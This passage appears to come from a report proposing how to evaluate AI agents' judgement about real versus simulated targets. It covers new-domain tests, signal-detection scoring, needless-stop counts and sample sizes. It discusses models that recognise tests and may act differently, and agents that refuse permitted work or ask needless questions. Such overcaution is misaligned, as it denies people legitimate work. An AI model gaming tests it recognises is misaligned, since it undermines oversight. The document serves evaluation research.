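Testing a model in a domain it did not see in training shows how far what it learned carries over. Anthropic already runs its sandbox tests on coding work outside security, but its training may cover that work too. An outside evaluator could choose a new domain after training has finished. For example, an agent might practise ordering laboratory supplies in a mock purchasing system and then receive a confirmation that appears to come from a genuine supplier. As in a hacking exercise, it would have to work out whether the order is real and whether anyone has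 authorised it.

Evaluators should write down their predictions before running these comparisons, as Kaur recommends doing with decision criteria. If better reasoning explains the trend, the gain should appear in every domain and grow when models have more room to reason. If targeted training explains it, the gain should be largest between branches and shrink in unfamiliar domains. Models that recognise the test could produce either pattern, so evaluators should also measure evaluation awareness in each comparison.

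### Counting needless stops

The test has to include ordinary work that the model should finish. Otherwise, an agent that refuses every task could get the top score because it never attacks anybody. Some of this work should involve real stakes and clear permission, such as repairing a live website at its owner's request. Some should be authorised attacks on practice machines. Evaluators should count how often the model stops and how often it asks about something its instructions already cover.

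The same signal detection formulas then apply to conduct. Stopping when the model has no permission to affect a real target is a hit, and stopping during permitted work is a false alarm. A model that always stops or never stops has a d′ of zero. This d′ can differ from the one for noticing, because a model might become much better at recognising real systems but no better at deciding which of them it may affect.

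Even a low rate of needless stopping matters because ordinary tasks are far more common than dangerous ones. If an agent meets 1,000 ordinary tasks for every dangerous one and stops needlessly in 5% of the ordinary ones, it will abandon 50 legitimate tasks for each harm it could prevent. Its users may look for a model that stops less often, and its developer will be under pressure to make it less cautious. Anthropic might have kept the early alignment environments in Mythos 5's training if it had measured needless stops and harm in the same test.

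A full round of this protocol would not need to be much larger than tests that evaluators already run. It could use 150 scenarios (100 frozen and 50 secret), each in four versions: with a reality cue, with a simulation cue, with a neutral cue, and as an ordinary task. Running each version twice on a new model, its predecessor and a long-term reference model would take 3,600 runs. UK AISI used 3,300 for its 100 scenarios and eight models. If the two runs of the same version of a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, each model's 300 runs per version would give an effective sample of 200. That would give about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harm from 30% to 18%. Comparing the models' results on the same scenarios would improve that chance somewhat. Detecting smaller changes would require more scenarios.
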